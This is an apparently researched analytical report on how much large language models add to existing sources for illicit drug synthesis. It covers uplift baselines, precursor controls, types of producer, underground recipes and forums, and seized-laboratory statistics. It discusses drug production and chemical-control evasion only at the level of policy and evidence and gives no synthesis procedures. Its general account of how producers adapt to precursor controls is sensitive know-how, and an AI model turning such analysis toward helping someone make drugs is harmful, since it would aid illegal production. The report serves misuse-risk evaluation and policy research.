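# How much language models add to existing sources for illicit drug synthesis

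## What uplift means and what illicit drug synthesis requires

Illicit drug synthesis is the manufacture of controlled drugs by chemical reaction without legal authority. Some drugs, such as methamphetamine and the opioid fentanyl, are made entirely from chemicals, while heroin and cocaine are made by chemically processing plant material. Clandestine laboratories range from kitchens to industrial plants, and the people who make drugs in them, called cooks, may or may not have training in chemistry. Cooks have long been able to learn from textbooks, scientific papers, websites and each other. Since late 2022 they have also had chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models and can answer follow-up questions when a user runs into trouble. Governments and AI companies want to know how much difference chatbots make.

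Marginal uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in their output, that a language model causes compared with what the same person could do without it. The baseline is the sources, tools and people that the person could use without a model. Establishing that baseline is most of the difficulty, because anyone can inspect a model's answer, but somebody has to reconstruct what the person would otherwise have found or whom they would have asked.

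Comparisons of this kind entered AI policy through the debate over openly downloadable models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging such models by how much risk they add beyond existing technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) urged lawmakers to make the same kind of comparison, including with search engines.

The word "uplift" has no agreed meaning, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several uses. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute applies the word to bad actors attempting harmful tasks. The AI company Anthropic also focuses on weapons but gives no method. OpenAI, another AI company, rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another. The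 same paper points out that "uplift" presupposes improvement, although a measured effect can be zero or negative. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report that some volunteers found the model's answers so long that sifting through them slowed the work down.

### Why a correct answer may add nothing

A model's willingness to answer depends on its training and safeguards and does not establish uplift, because the answer can be wrong. Even a correct answer adds nothing for a reader who already had it or has no means of acting on it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make this point about weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They define uplift relative to public tools alone, and in their study they found expert-level instructions across the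 weapon types but could confirm material uplift for only one.

Suppose someone who has never replaced a snapped gear cable on a bicycle asks a chatbot how to do it and gets clear, correct instructions. With no manual, internet or helpful neighbour, they would have a 10 per cent chance of a working bicycle by evening, and the instructions raise that to 60 per cent (the numbers are invented). The uplift is 50 percentage points. If they had a shelf of good repair manuals, their chance without the chatbot would already be 55 per cent, and the same instructions would add only five points. If they had help from a friend who used to work in a bicycle shop, the repair would be close to certain anyway, and the instructions would add almost nothing. A researcher who graded only the instructions would give them the same mark in all three cases.

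So the estimate of uplift depends heavily on the baseline, and the right baseline depends on the decision. For what language models add as a class, the baseline is a world without them. For a regulator considering one more release, it is a world where older models stay available, and the new one may add much less.

Even the simpler comparison is hard to set up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual control group as people with basic internet access, sometimes restricted to something like the online resources of 2023 to keep AI out. This leaves many choices open and may not match the real baseline. Control participants can also consult a chatbot at home after hours. Drug production adds a further gap, because many real producers may have an experienced partner, while a volunteer alone with a search engine does not.

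### Four possible bottlenecks

If the cyclist has no spare cable and the shops are shut, even good instructions are useless. The cable is then the bottleneck, meaning the input whose shortage limits production, so more of the other inputs helps little. In illicit synthesis, the bottleneck could be precursors (the chemicals that end up in the drug), equipment, tacit skill or information. A language model supplies information directly. The main question is how far it can substitute for the other three.

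Precursors limit production if output falls when their supply falls and recovers when a new source opens, while the cooks' knowledge stays the same. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 37 attempts to restrict supply and judged 14 effective. The successes are good evidence of a bottleneck at those times and places. The failures are harder to interpret because some restrictions covered chemicals that producers were not using, so they don't show how much production would have fallen if the chemicals in use had become scarce.

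If equipment were the bottleneck, producers with plenty of chemicals would keep making small amounts until they got better apparatus, and then output would jump. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025), a yearly report from the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, describes laboratories with pressurised vessels and custom-made glassware. Of the roughly 500 incidents that governments shared through the Board's platform in the year to November 2024, 130 involved equipment. These incidents establish that there is demand for equipment, but not that a lack of it forced anyone to stop production.

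Tacit skill is practical ability that people gain by doing or watching and that written instructions convey poorly. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) count fine points of procedure, troubleshooting ability, and an experienced sense of what is about to go wrong as tacit skill. It is the limiting factor when people with the same instructions, chemicals and glassware get very different results, and the gap closes with practice or with an experienced person present.

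Whether a language model can pass on any of this is an open empirical question. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", their term for competence at the bench. In their preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, seemed to fix the problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this error is a poor guide to what they can do now.

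Information is the binding constraint if producers who have materials, apparatus and some bench experience fail because they lack a fact or a procedure, and start to succeed once they have it in writing. The clearest evidence would be production starting in a new place after a document spreads there, with no change in people or supplies. If people with good instructions keep failing, they lack something other than information.

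These inputs can partly replace one another. Knowing another way to make a drug may ease a shortage of one precursor, and good advice may reduce the practice a producer needs. So even if evidence shows that precursor supply limits production, a language model could still be useful to producers. Its effect on that limit depends on whether it makes the precursor problem easier to solve, and for which producers.

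### Precursors and how governments control them

A precursor becomes part of the finished drug's molecule. An essential chemical is used in production but does not become part of the molecule, and Giommoni and colleagues include catalysts in this group. A production route is the general way of making a drug, identified just by the class of precursor it starts from. One route to methamphetamine, for example, starts from decongestants found in cold medicines, and another starts from a separate class of industrial chemicals. Controlling one class may therefore push producers towards another.

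International control rests on the UN drug trafficking convention of 1988, to which 191 states and the European Union are parties. Its Tables I and II listed 51 chemicals at the start of 2025. Article 12 requires each party to monitor international trade in these chemicals, with manufacturers and traders reporting suspicious orders (UNODC, 1988). Each party must also provide for seizure where there is enough evidence of illicit use, and require proper labels and documents on shipments. An importing country can ask to be told the quantity, parties and expected date before every export of a Table I chemical. States may choose whether to license domestic manufacturers. For equipment, article 13 leaves states to take "such measures as they deem appropriate".

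The Board has run an online platform for these notices since 2006. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports about 500,000 notices so far. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, reports more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025 and one stopped shipment of three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. The platform covers declared trade, so the number of notices measures diligence in legal commerce but is a poor measure of smuggling.

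National law can go further. Most of the interventions that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed applied to retail sales, with caps on purchases, storage rules and a duty to record customers' details. The European Union has one regulation for internal trade and another for external trade, and both list substances individually. *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026) describes a December 2025 plan to merge the two regulations into a framework that adapts faster.

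The lists of controlled chemicals lag behind the precursors that criminal networks use. The European Commission reports that these networks increasingly turn to designer precursors, which are close relatives of controlled chemicals, made to fall outside the law and with no known legitimate use. Governments have begun to respond by listing families of chemicals. In March 2024 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add 18 substances, 16 of them designer precursors in two closely related series, and the controls took effect that December. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), announced controls on nine more precursors from September 2026. Yet only 18 of the 147 chemicals in the incidents that governments shared with the Board in 2023–24 were under international control. That comparison is by number of chemicals rather than weight, so it exaggerates the gap if a few controlled precursors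 still account for most production.

These controls restrict goods, so a person with perfect instructions still has to obtain the chemicals. But controlling chemicals by list also makes chemical knowledge more valuable, because somebody has to devise each new substitute. That person probably works for a large organisation, or sells to one, and has little need of a chatbot for textbook chemistry.

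### Three types of producer

The lone novice has no useful training, experienced partner or trade supplier, and may be short of all four inputs at once. A language model can potentially help this group most because their baseline is lowest, but a novice who gets good instructions may still be short of the other inputs.

A small local group makes drugs repeatedly, for its members or for nearby customers, and may have a cook who learned from someone else and can help the others in person. While the cook is around, written advice probably adds little, and the group is more likely to be limited by access to precursors. If the cook leaves or goes to prison, the group becomes more like a novice, and a model could help it much more.

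A large criminal organisation can hire chemists, import in bulk and order equipment. The INCB glossary defines an industrial-scale laboratory as one whose output is limited only by access to enough chemicals and by the logistics and workers to handle them. The definition assumes that nothing else limits output, which would need to be tested. If that is roughly right, general chemical information adds little at that level. Even so, a one per cent increase in a very large output could add more kilograms than a novice going from failure to success. Anyone estimating uplift has to say whether they mean an increase in a person's chance of success or in the amount of drug that person makes.

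### Why drugs are a different problem from weapons

Most studies of AI uplift in misuse are about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their methods are useful for studying illicit drug synthesis, but their results only partly apply to it.

Drug production is profitable only if the producer can keep doing it, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. People learn as they repeat a task, so help that is decisive at the start may soon be worth very little. Output over months is therefore as important a measure as the first success. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard skill as a main barrier in biology partly because biological agents replicate, using equipment and supplies that people of modest means can get. Drugs do not replicate, and every batch uses up more precursor, so a finding that skill stops novices in a biology laboratory does not show what stops drug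 producers.

Drug producers also have paying customers, and the revenue buys equipment, chemicals and other people's experience, all of which belong in the baseline. Because those customers already have suppliers, a newcomer helped by a language model may mostly take business from existing sellers. This displacement means that uplift for one person can be large while the total supply of drugs hardly changes.

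For a researcher, the biggest difference between illicit drugs and weapons of mass destruction is the record of past cases. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* notes that conspiracies to use weapons of mass destruction are very rare, whereas fentanyl trafficking is widespread. Weapons researchers therefore have to rely heavily on simulated plans and harmless stand-in tasks, while drug researchers can study seized laboratories, price series and interviews with producers. Much of this material predates language models, so it provides direct evidence about the baseline.

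American policy has recently made the distinction between illicit drugs and chemical weapons less clear. In December 2025, President Trump (2025), in *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, applied that designation to illicit fentanyl and its core precursors and called the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". The comparison has some basis. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow with a gas that many believe was related to fentanyl, and more than 100 people died. But as PolitiFact notes, the order is mainly about manufacture, trafficking and sale. The designation doesn't change the producers' suppliers, customers and competitors, which an estimate of uplift has to model.

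The kinds of evidence available differ in which bottlenecks they can reveal:

| Evidence | Bottlenecks it bears on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Written sources available without a model | Information | Access to a text is not ability to use it |
| Records of seized laboratories | Equipment and precursors; skill indirectly | Police find only some sites |
| Chemical profiling of seized drugs | Precursors, through changes of route | No trace of how the cook learned |
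| Precursor crackdowns | Precursors | Other events at the same time can mislead |
| Interviews and surveys of producers | All four, tacit skill especially | Faulty memory; few producers agree to talk |
| Controlled trials with people | Tacit skill and information | Organisers usually supply the materials |
| Tests of model answers | Information | No person has to carry anything out |

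## Written sources available without a language model

Someone who wants to make a drug without a language model can read research papers, patents, underground manuals, web forums, and material on the dark web, which is reachable only with special software. Chemists and drug cooks wrote some of these sources for their own peers, so a text that is clear to a trained chemist may be useless to a lone novice.

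### Research papers and patents

Illicit producers were copying published research before most homes had an internet connection. In the 1990s David Nichols, a chemist at Purdue University, published work on a compound similar to MDMA (ecstasy). Underground chemists made and distributed it, and by 2002 six people had died after taking it, according to KUNC's *Chemist laments illicit drugmakers use of his discoveries* (2011). Medical Xpress (2011) reported that Nichols estimated at least five of his hundreds of compounds had become street drugs. Illicit producers apparently ignored nearly all the others, so somebody had to pick out the few that would sell.

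Drugs from old research can reach the illicit market decades later. Foreign laboratories now make an opioid that the drug company Upjohn developed in the 1970s, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. Other compounds reached the market much faster. Yeager's *How K2 and Other Synthetic Cannabinoids Got Their Start in the Lab* describes one that John Huffman of Clemson University made in 2004 and published in 2005. A few years later, federal agencies were calling Huffman because the compound was turning up in incense. By 2011 the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily banned five synthetic cannabinoids, and Huffman had invented the three most widely used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist's research produces a dangerous high* (2011).

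The New York Times returned to the subject in March 2026 with an article on the internet as the "cookbook" of the drug trade, linked on the website of CFSRE (2026), an American forensic research centre. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, ran what appears to be a shortened version, *Internet a cookbook for the drug trade*. It describes a cannabis-like molecule that Alexandros Makriyannis published in 2001. The patent proposed it for pain, glaucoma and other conditions. No medicine came of it, but within several years illicit manufacturers had copied and modified it. Some scientists have since tried to get ahead of the manufacturers by predicting which dangerous drugs might come next, but manufacturers can copy those predictions too.

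A paper of this kind provides a producer with a molecule, some evidence of its effects, and usually an account of how the chemists made it, written for trained readers. Patent law similarly requires inventors to disclose enough for a person skilled in the field to repeat the invention.

The papers contain very little about safety in people, but this did not stop producers. In a 2011 essay in *Nature*, Nichols complained that entrepreneurs used "the scant information we publish" to market drugs after checking, at most, that they did not kill immediately. A gap in the literature limits production only if producers need the missing information. They need to know that a compound works, but their customers bear most of the remaining risk. A language model that explained a compound's long-term toxicity would therefore fill a gap in the literature but probably not increase production.

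### How much copying there is

Counts of new psychoactive substances, which are drugs outside the two main UN drug treaties that may threaten public health, give a rough idea of the scale. By August 2026, the UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC (2026), had received reports of 1,525 of them from 155 countries and territories. DT Next gives an earlier total of 1,446, up from 643 a decade before. The number in circulation is more informative than this running total, which can only grow even though the average substance lasts less than two years in a national market. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) puts the number in circulation at 755 in 2024, including 118 that laboratories identified for the first time. The provisional figures for 2025/6 are 698 and 110.

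These figures do not count how many papers were copied. In UNODC's *The Challenge of NPS* (2024), "new" means recently available, not necessarily newly invented. The totals also depend on how many countries test for unfamiliar drugs and report what they find. Chemists establish the link to published research by comparing the molecules. *Designer drugs*, a review in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, identifies precedents in medicinal chemistry that clandestine laboratories used to develop more potent and longer-lasting opioids, amphetamines and cannabinoids.

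According to the same review, this kind of manufacture grew exponentially between 2012 and 2018, years before the public had chatbots. So a rise in new substances after 2022 would not by itself be evidence of uplift. It would have to be compared with the earlier growth. Bans also complicate the comparison, because they give producers a reason to look for new substances regardless of the tools they have.

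The latest example is the move from nitazenes to orphines, two classes of very potent synthetic opioid. *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) reports that China controlled ten nitazenes in 2024 and the whole class in July 2025. Reports of nitazenes from American forensic laboratories almost halved in 2025, while reports of orphines rose from 17 to 165. Experts whom Moens consulted attribute much of the nitazene decline to the Chinese controls, though local measures may have contributed. China banned orphines as a class in October 2026. By 2025 manufacturers could have consulted a language model about what to make next, and this episode doesn't show whether they did. But producers had already moved from one synthetic opioid to another without one.

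### Manuals, recipes and forums

Underground manuals circulated in print before the web, which made them much easier to copy and find. The DEA used to restrict its bulletin on drug analysis, partly because it contained information about synthesis. An undated press article reposted by Rave.ca argues that this secrecy became "irrelevant" once underground chemists went online. The article is a weak source, but it is an early example of an argument people now make about language models.

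In *Shake and Bake*, Vidal and Décary-Hétu (2018) collected methamphetamine recipes from the internet and analysed them qualitatively, paying particular attention to the effect of American legislation. They used the framework of the "criminal script", a breakdown of a crime into steps that offenders can share and revise. They found that recipes adapted to restrictions on a precursor by relying on finished products that still contained it, and to quotas by calling for smaller quantities. Vidal and Décary-Hétu suggest that producers keep up with legislation and revise their recipes to match.

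This is good evidence that at least some recipe writers do so. It is weaker evidence about producers in general, because finding a recipe online does not show that anyone followed it or that it worked. A qualitative analysis also identifies kinds of change without estimating how common they are.

Still, the study implies that the written baseline changes over time. Once one capable person revises a recipe to suit a new law and posts it, everyone else can read it. A language model that could make the same revision would add most before somebody posts one, or for a producer whose circumstances differ from the author's.

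*The online environment* (Phair, 2016), a monograph for Australia's National Drug Law Enforcement Research Fund, examines the internet's role in drug crime more broadly. It combines a literature review, interviews with police specialists, prosecutors, social researchers and policymakers in Europe and North America, and two automated investigations. In the first, software searched Google for offers of ecstasy and ketamine. It found many genuine offers, but also irrelevant results such as the website of Rolls-Royce, whose mascot is called the Spirit of Ecstasy. In the second, researchers gave a dummy social media account an interest in stimulants and their precursors, and none of the advertisements it received over three months was for illicit drugs.

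Neither investigation included a search for recipes. Phair reports that instructions for making drugs are easy to obtain, but supports this largely with older government documents, including material from the US Justice Department and a 2010 submission by Australian customs. The monograph is therefore much better evidence about advertising than about the quantity or quality of synthesis instructions.

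Two of its cases are useful, though. In one, American authorities arrested two chemistry doctoral students, in Georgia and Arizona, who had used instructions from the internet to make MDMA, methamphetamine and precursors, and who emailed each other about their progress. The instructions seem to have helped, but the students also had years of training and a colleague to ask. In the other, customs officers in 2012 examined 12 parcels of drugs on their way to a Melbourne man. Police found texts on drug manufacture on his laptop, but the search terms that Phair lists from it concern parcels, customs and a darknet market, not chemistry. The texts were probably not a sign that he was making drugs, since he was getting finished drugs in the post.

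Phair discusses the dark web mostly as a place to buy and sell drugs, and few studies have measured the instructions that circulate there. A darknet market may give a lone user a reason not to make drugs at all, and a small group that wants to sell drugs could buy stock there instead of producing it.

Unlike manuals, web forums let readers ask questions. In *Home Manufacture of Drugs*, Grund and Alves examined discussions of three homemade drugs on public, English-language forums. They found 614 threads on five websites and kept 36, by 104 users, after removing duplicates, news reports, polls and incomprehensible posts. Moderators shut down questions about synthesis, in line with the forums' harm-reduction principles, and experienced members told novices not to try it.

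On these forums, the texts were easier to get than help from members. Grund and Alves chose open sites that anybody could find, and members of forums that specialise in clandestine chemistry may well be more forthcoming. But a lone novice would probably start with those open sites.

### Whether a reader can use the text

Finding a source is the easiest part for most drugs. Phair describes recipes for LSD as readily available online, but says the synthesis needs the knowledge and skills of a trained chemist. A language model might matter in helping someone without that training follow a recipe.

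A novice who finds conflicting accounts has few ways to judge which is right. Phair reports a dispute about the quality of drug information online. There is evidence that many websites give harmful advice about treating adverse effects, but also a claim that much of the information is accurate, including synthesis procedures, at least for hallucinogens. Phair's source for the second claim is a drug-information website, which has an obvious interest in making it. The evidence of harmful advice concerns medical treatment and may not apply to chemistry.

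This evidence doesn't give an error rate for the written sources. To measure one, researchers would need to sample texts as a real reader would encounter them and have chemists grade each for errors and omissions without knowing its source. They could publish the scores and keep the corrections private. Without such a study, any claim that online recipes are mostly wrong or mostly work is a guess. This is a serious problem for estimates of uplift, because a model that is right 80 per cent of the time is much better than sources that are right 40 per cent of the time but worse than sources that are right 95 per cent of the time.

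Chemists writing for other chemists leave out what any colleague would know, so even a correct text is incomplete. Cooks often learn the rest from other cooks. Grund and Alves note that one of the homemade products they studied may or may not contain the intended drug, depending on the cook's skill and the starting materials. A language model could plausibly explain an unfamiliar term or supply a missing piece of theory, but it is less clear that it could detect from a novice's description that the materials were wrong.

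Adapting a text to different circumstances has so far required the most expertise. Vidal and Décary-Hétu found that recipe writers do some of this adapting for readers who make methamphetamine on a small scale. For new synthetic drugs, a few specialists seem to do it for the whole market. Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, describes a small group of "armchair chemists" who search the medical literature for forgotten molecules. A capable model could make such searches quicker and open them to more people. However, CFSRE (2026) quotes its director, Alex Krotulski, as calling the illicit development of more potent drugs "trial and error". If he is right, these chemists still have to make and test the molecules they find.

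### "It is all online already"

People who doubt that language models add much often say that the information is already on the internet. This is true for many drugs, and a model that only reproduced an available text would add little. The argument was also sensible for the DEA's bulletin, because officials were deciding whether to release a fixed document when closely similar information was available elsewhere.

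A language model could still help a novice even if everything is already online. Let *f* be the chance that a lone novice finds at least one workable text, *j* the chance that they then pick it over the bad ones, and *g* the chance that they then fill its gaps. Their chance of getting a workable plan is *f* × *j* × *g*. If everything is online, *f* is high, but *j* and *g* could still be low. With invented values of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.4, the novice's chance is 19 per cent. Perfect access would raise it only to 20 per cent, but a model that improved the novice's judgement enough to raise *j* to 0.8 would raise it to about 30 per cent.

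Searching written sources also takes time, which is missing from the argument. Grund and Alves discarded 578 of their 614 threads. They were selecting for research rather than for cooking, but a novice faces similar clutter. Phair also mentions anecdotal reports of websites set up to steal the identities of people searching for drugs. A chatbot might reduce days of searching to an afternoon. That would save a large organisation only a little of its chemist's time, but it might lead a curious novice to go ahead instead of giving up. Phair has a similar worry, that abundant advice may entice casual users to experiment.

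Making a drug also requires getting chemicals and equipment and risking injury and prison. Anyone willing to do all that will probably put up with some tedious reading, so it seems that many people who give up at the reading stage would have given up later anyway. Hours saved are therefore a poor measure of uplift unless researchers also know how many people would have quit without a language model, and how many of those would have gone on to produce anything.

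The claim that language models add something is harder to dismiss for interactive help, where public written sources are weakest. A manual can't answer questions, and the moderators in Grund and Alves's study closed the threads where novices asked them. A model that answered would fill the role of an experienced partner in a small group, at least for problems the user can describe in words. Nobody fills that role in an internet-only control group.

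A novice with better information still needs precursors, equipment and skill. If the novice in the example has a one in ten chance of getting the materials and carrying out the plan, the increase from 19 to 30 per cent becomes one from 1.9 to 3.0 per cent. Someone who thinks models are useless because the information is online could then be wrong about the reason but nearly right about the size of the effect, since these other requirements keep it small.

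## Records of seized laboratories

People who ran seized laboratories had found a place to work, bought or built apparatus and obtained at least some chemicals, so police records of these laboratories are the best physical evidence of what producers have besides information. The records are much weaker evidence of how producers learned, mainly because investigators collected them for other purposes.

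### What investigators write down

American police report their finds to a national database using the DEA's *National Clandestine Laboratory Seizure Report*. The 2004 version of the form defines a laboratory as "a sufficient combination of apparatus and chemicals" that has made, or could make, controlled drugs. Officers tick a second box if they find chemicals or glassware without enough evidence of manufacture, and a third for dumped waste.

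For a laboratory, officers record the kind of building, whether it was running, the general process, the drugs and chemicals present, and whether the equipment was homemade or professional. They also record injuries, deaths, and each suspect's role, such as cook, financier, broker or courier. The form has no box for the cook's education or experience, the source of the instructions, or failed batches. Officers could put these in the remarks, but only some would, so researchers can't get a reliable count of, for example, how many cooks worked from a downloaded recipe.

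The form doesn't record skill directly, which makes sense because it is meant to produce investigative leads and justify budgets. Anyone interested in skill has to infer it from other entries, and the most tempting one to use is the estimate of capacity.

### Capacity is not output

The capacity entry is the officer's best estimate of how much the site could have made in one cooking cycle, given what was there. *Clandestine Laboratory Capability* (Angelos, 2010) describes three ways for a forensic chemist to estimate this more carefully. The ideal is the actual yield, which requires knowing how much precursor the cook used, how much drug came out and how pure it was. If some of that information is missing, the chemist can reconstruct the yield from notes, sales lists, receipts and statements. The last option is the theoretical yield, which assumes that all of the precursor turned into pure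 drug.

American prosecutors have a reason to prefer the theoretical figure. According to Angelos, Supreme Court decisions moved the question of capacity from sentencing to trial, where it must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, and only the theoretical calculation meets that standard. But the calculation assumes that every cook is perfect, so it contains no information about skill.

A site's output over a year is roughly *C* × *n* × *s* × *y*, where *C* is the theoretical capacity per batch, *n* is the number of batches attempted, *s* is the share that produce a usable drug, and *y* is the fraction of the theoretical yield that those batches reach. In an invented example, two sites each have a capacity of one kilogram per batch. At the first, an experienced cook attempts 40 batches, with *s* at 0.9 and *y* at 0.6, and makes 21.6 kilograms. At the second, a novice attempts four, with *s*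 at 0.25 and *y* at 0.2, and makes 0.2 kilograms. The first site produces over a hundred times as much as the second, although both have the same capacity entry.

A language model that helped the novice would mostly change *s* and *y*, and perhaps *n* if early success encouraged another attempt. Seizure records mostly give *C*, and even that figure depends on when the site was seized, since a site looks bigger the day after a delivery of chemicals than the day before.

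Cases that record actual yield could be very useful, because dividing it by theoretical yield directly measures how well the cook did. If forensic laboratories pooled these ratios for small sites, researchers could check whether they improved after late 2022, though only among cooks whom police caught.

### American seizures before the web

The oldest of the main case series, from the DEA, is Frank's (1983) *Clandestine Drug Laboratory Situation in the United States*, which reviewed 751 laboratories seized in the 45 months to September 1981. Frank wrote it to tell forensic chemists which kinds of site and method they were likely to encounter, not to study who the operators were or how they divided the work.

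*Seizures of illegal drug laboratories by the Drug Enforcement Administration*, from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, gives counts by drug for nearly the same period as Frank's review. Its total for the fiscal years 1978 to 1981 is 831, which differs from Frank's partly because fiscal 1978 began three months before the period he reviewed. Of these laboratories, 419 made methamphetamine, 216 made PCP (a hallucinogenic anaesthetic), 56 made amphetamine and 46 made the sedative methaqualone. In 1996, almost all the laboratories made methamphetamine (733 of 763).

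People evidently set up hundreds of laboratories without chatbots, and mostly without the web. Laboratories later concentrated on one drug, probably more because of demand, precursors and the relative ease of making it than because of a general shortage of chemical knowledge, which would have held back every drug.

LSD is an exception. Only 22 of the 7,972 laboratories the DEA seized over 22 years were LSD laboratories. The low count could reflect a skill bottleneck, since LSD is hard to make. But it could also mean that a few sites were enough to supply the whole market, which is plausible for a drug with such tiny doses, or that LSD chemists were unusually good at hiding.

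Growth in laboratory seizures is not a good measure of growth in production. *Stronger Crackdown Needed on Clandestine Laboratories Manufacturing Dangerous Drugs* (1981), a report to Congress by the US Comptroller General, counts 33 seizures in 1975 and 234 in 1980, and attributes the rise to the efforts of a few DEA offices. The sevenfold increase may therefore mostly reflect changes in policing.

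### Thirty-three laboratories in British Columbia

*Clandestine Drug Laboratories in British Columbia* (Diplock, Kirkland and colleagues, 2005) reviews the police files on all 48 laboratory cases that came to police attention in the province in the two years to March 2005. Excluding waste dumps, chemical stores and cannabis extraction sites left 33 laboratories, 27 of which made methamphetamine or ecstasy tablets consisting mainly of methamphetamine. Of the 33, 16 were running when police arrived, ten were assembled but idle, and seven were packed up.

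Among both the running and the idle laboratories, 60 per cent could make five kilograms or more in a single synthesis. The equipment was professionally manufactured in 62 per cent of cases, handmade in 16 per cent and a mixture in 22 per cent. Diplock and colleagues say that sites with more capacity were also more sophisticated. This is plausible, but readers can't check it because they break down the equipment figures by whether a site was running, not by capacity.

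The report also calls the operators "amateur chemists" and the sites makeshift, descriptions that are hard to reconcile with its own figures on scale and equipment. The "amateur" label isn't based on data about training. The researchers coded 38 items for each site and 65 for each suspect, but none covered schooling or the suspect's job at the site. One item was the recipe or general method, but the report gives no results for it.

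Suspects were 33 years old on average, and 47 per cent had at least one previous conviction. Those with a record averaged 13 convictions, and it appears that 29 per cent of them had an earlier conviction for producing drugs, which could include growing cannabis. Some suspects had therefore probably made drugs before, and many had spent years around others who might teach them or sell them chemicals. Comparing language models only with a search engine would leave out much of this existing experience and help.

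### Who does the work

In *Crime Script Analysis of Drug Manufacturing In Clandestine Laboratories*, Chiu, Leclerc and Townsley (2011) analysed the content of 25 court cases and built a seven-stage crime script, the same kind of step-by-step breakdown that Vidal and Décary-Hétu later applied to recipes. They conclude that measures aimed at location, chemicals and equipment might disrupt the whole process most.

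The conclusion is about where to intervene, and it doesn't show that skill is plentiful. Police can watch a building or seize apparatus, but they can't take away a cook's knowledge. Court cases also involve people who got far enough to be prosecuted, so a person who gave up because nothing worked is unlikely to be among the 25.

Still, help with one stage of a seven-stage process can improve the result only so much. Suppose each stage independently has an 80 per cent chance of success (again, an invented number). The chance of completing all seven is about 21 per cent, and making one stage certain raises it only to 26 per cent. To raise it much further, a language model would have to help with several stages, or with one that was especially likely to fail.

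A script separates the tasks but doesn't show how many people share them. *Clandestine Methamphetamine Labs* (Scott and Dedel, 2006), a guide for American police, lists four main roles: an operator who runs the site, a cook, workers who do the menial and dangerous jobs, and security staff. Some operators do the cooking themselves, while others hire a cook, and some cooks work for several trafficking organisations.

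The guide says that few cooks have much formal training in chemistry and that most learn from other offenders, including relatives, or from underground instructions. It cites a 2003 study in which the internet played a relatively minor role and the average cook taught someone else about once every 90 days. The same study estimated that 250,000 people had learned to cook methamphetamine in the Los Angeles area within three years. That figure is hard to believe as a count of real people and may be an extrapolation, since 60 cooks would become about that many if every pupil went on to teach at the same rate. The more modest claim, that cooks usually learn from someone they know, doesn't depend on this estimate.

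Scott and Dedel add that many people can learn to make small batches, but relatively few develop the skill to make large batches of high quality. *Clandestine Labs*, a response by the drug-reform group DRCNet to an older DEA text, reproduces the agency's similar view that skill and equipment needs vary by drug, and that some operators have no training while others hire chemists. Together, these sources suggest that people can make methamphetamine on a small scale without formal education, although they might need practical instruction. Neither source supports the same conclusion for drugs that are harder to make.

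### Europe's laboratories in 2024

The best recent counts come from EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026). EU countries dismantle thousands of illicit production sites a year, mostly for growing cannabis. The main counts for other drugs in 2024 were:

| Drug | Sites | Where authorities found them |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | 252 | Czechia 184, Netherlands 23, Bulgaria 18, Poland 11, Germany 5, Spain 4, Austria 2, Belgium 2, Slovakia 2, Romania 1 |
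| Amphetamine | 110 | Netherlands 33, Poland 29, Germany 28, Belgium 11, Sweden 3, Austria 2, Italy 2, Bulgaria 1, Spain 1 |
| Synthetic cathinones (stimulants) | 63 | Poland 47, Netherlands 11, Germany 3, Latvia 1, Lithuania 1 |
| MDMA | 59 | Netherlands 47, Spain 7, Belgium 4, Germany 1 |
| Cocaine (processing) | 42 | Netherlands 24, Spain 7, Belgium 4, Portugal 4, Italy 2, Germany 1 |

Another 20 sites handled heroin, but these were for cutting and packaging. There was also one ketamine site, and Polish authorities found a large methadone facility with 195 kilograms of the drug.

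Czechia had 73 per cent of the methamphetamine laboratories, and Belgium and the Netherlands together had 10 per cent. This doesn't mean that Czechia made most of the methamphetamine. EUDA says that smaller sites probably supply local markets, while larger ones, found mostly in Belgium and the Netherlands but also in Poland, Germany and Spain, supply both local and non-EU markets.

Scott and Dedel report that perhaps 90 per cent of American methamphetamine laboratories were small, but that the large ones produced up to 80 per cent of the drug. If both figures are right, the average large site made about 36 times as much as the average small one. If that ratio held in Europe, and all 25 Belgian and Dutch sites were large and all 184 Czech sites small, the Belgian and Dutch sites would account for about 83 per cent of the three countries' output. These assumptions are crude, and EUDA says that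 the output capacity of production sites is uncertain. But ranking the countries by output could easily reverse their ranking by number of sites. If chatbots helped a hundred more people in Czechia start small laboratories, the EU count of sites would rise sharply, but European supply might barely change.

The Dutch figures also suggest some division of labour between sites. In addition to laboratories that made the drugs, Dutch authorities dismantled 27 that made the main precursor of amphetamine and 24 that made the main precursor of MDMA. A producer who can buy a precursor has less need to know how to make it. But EUDA notes that some laboratories can make several drugs, because similar stimulants need similar precursors and equipment. Knowing how to make another drug could be useful in those laboratories, since they already have much of what production requires. However, 62 of the 63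 cathinone sites made only one drug.

### Whether equipment holds producers back

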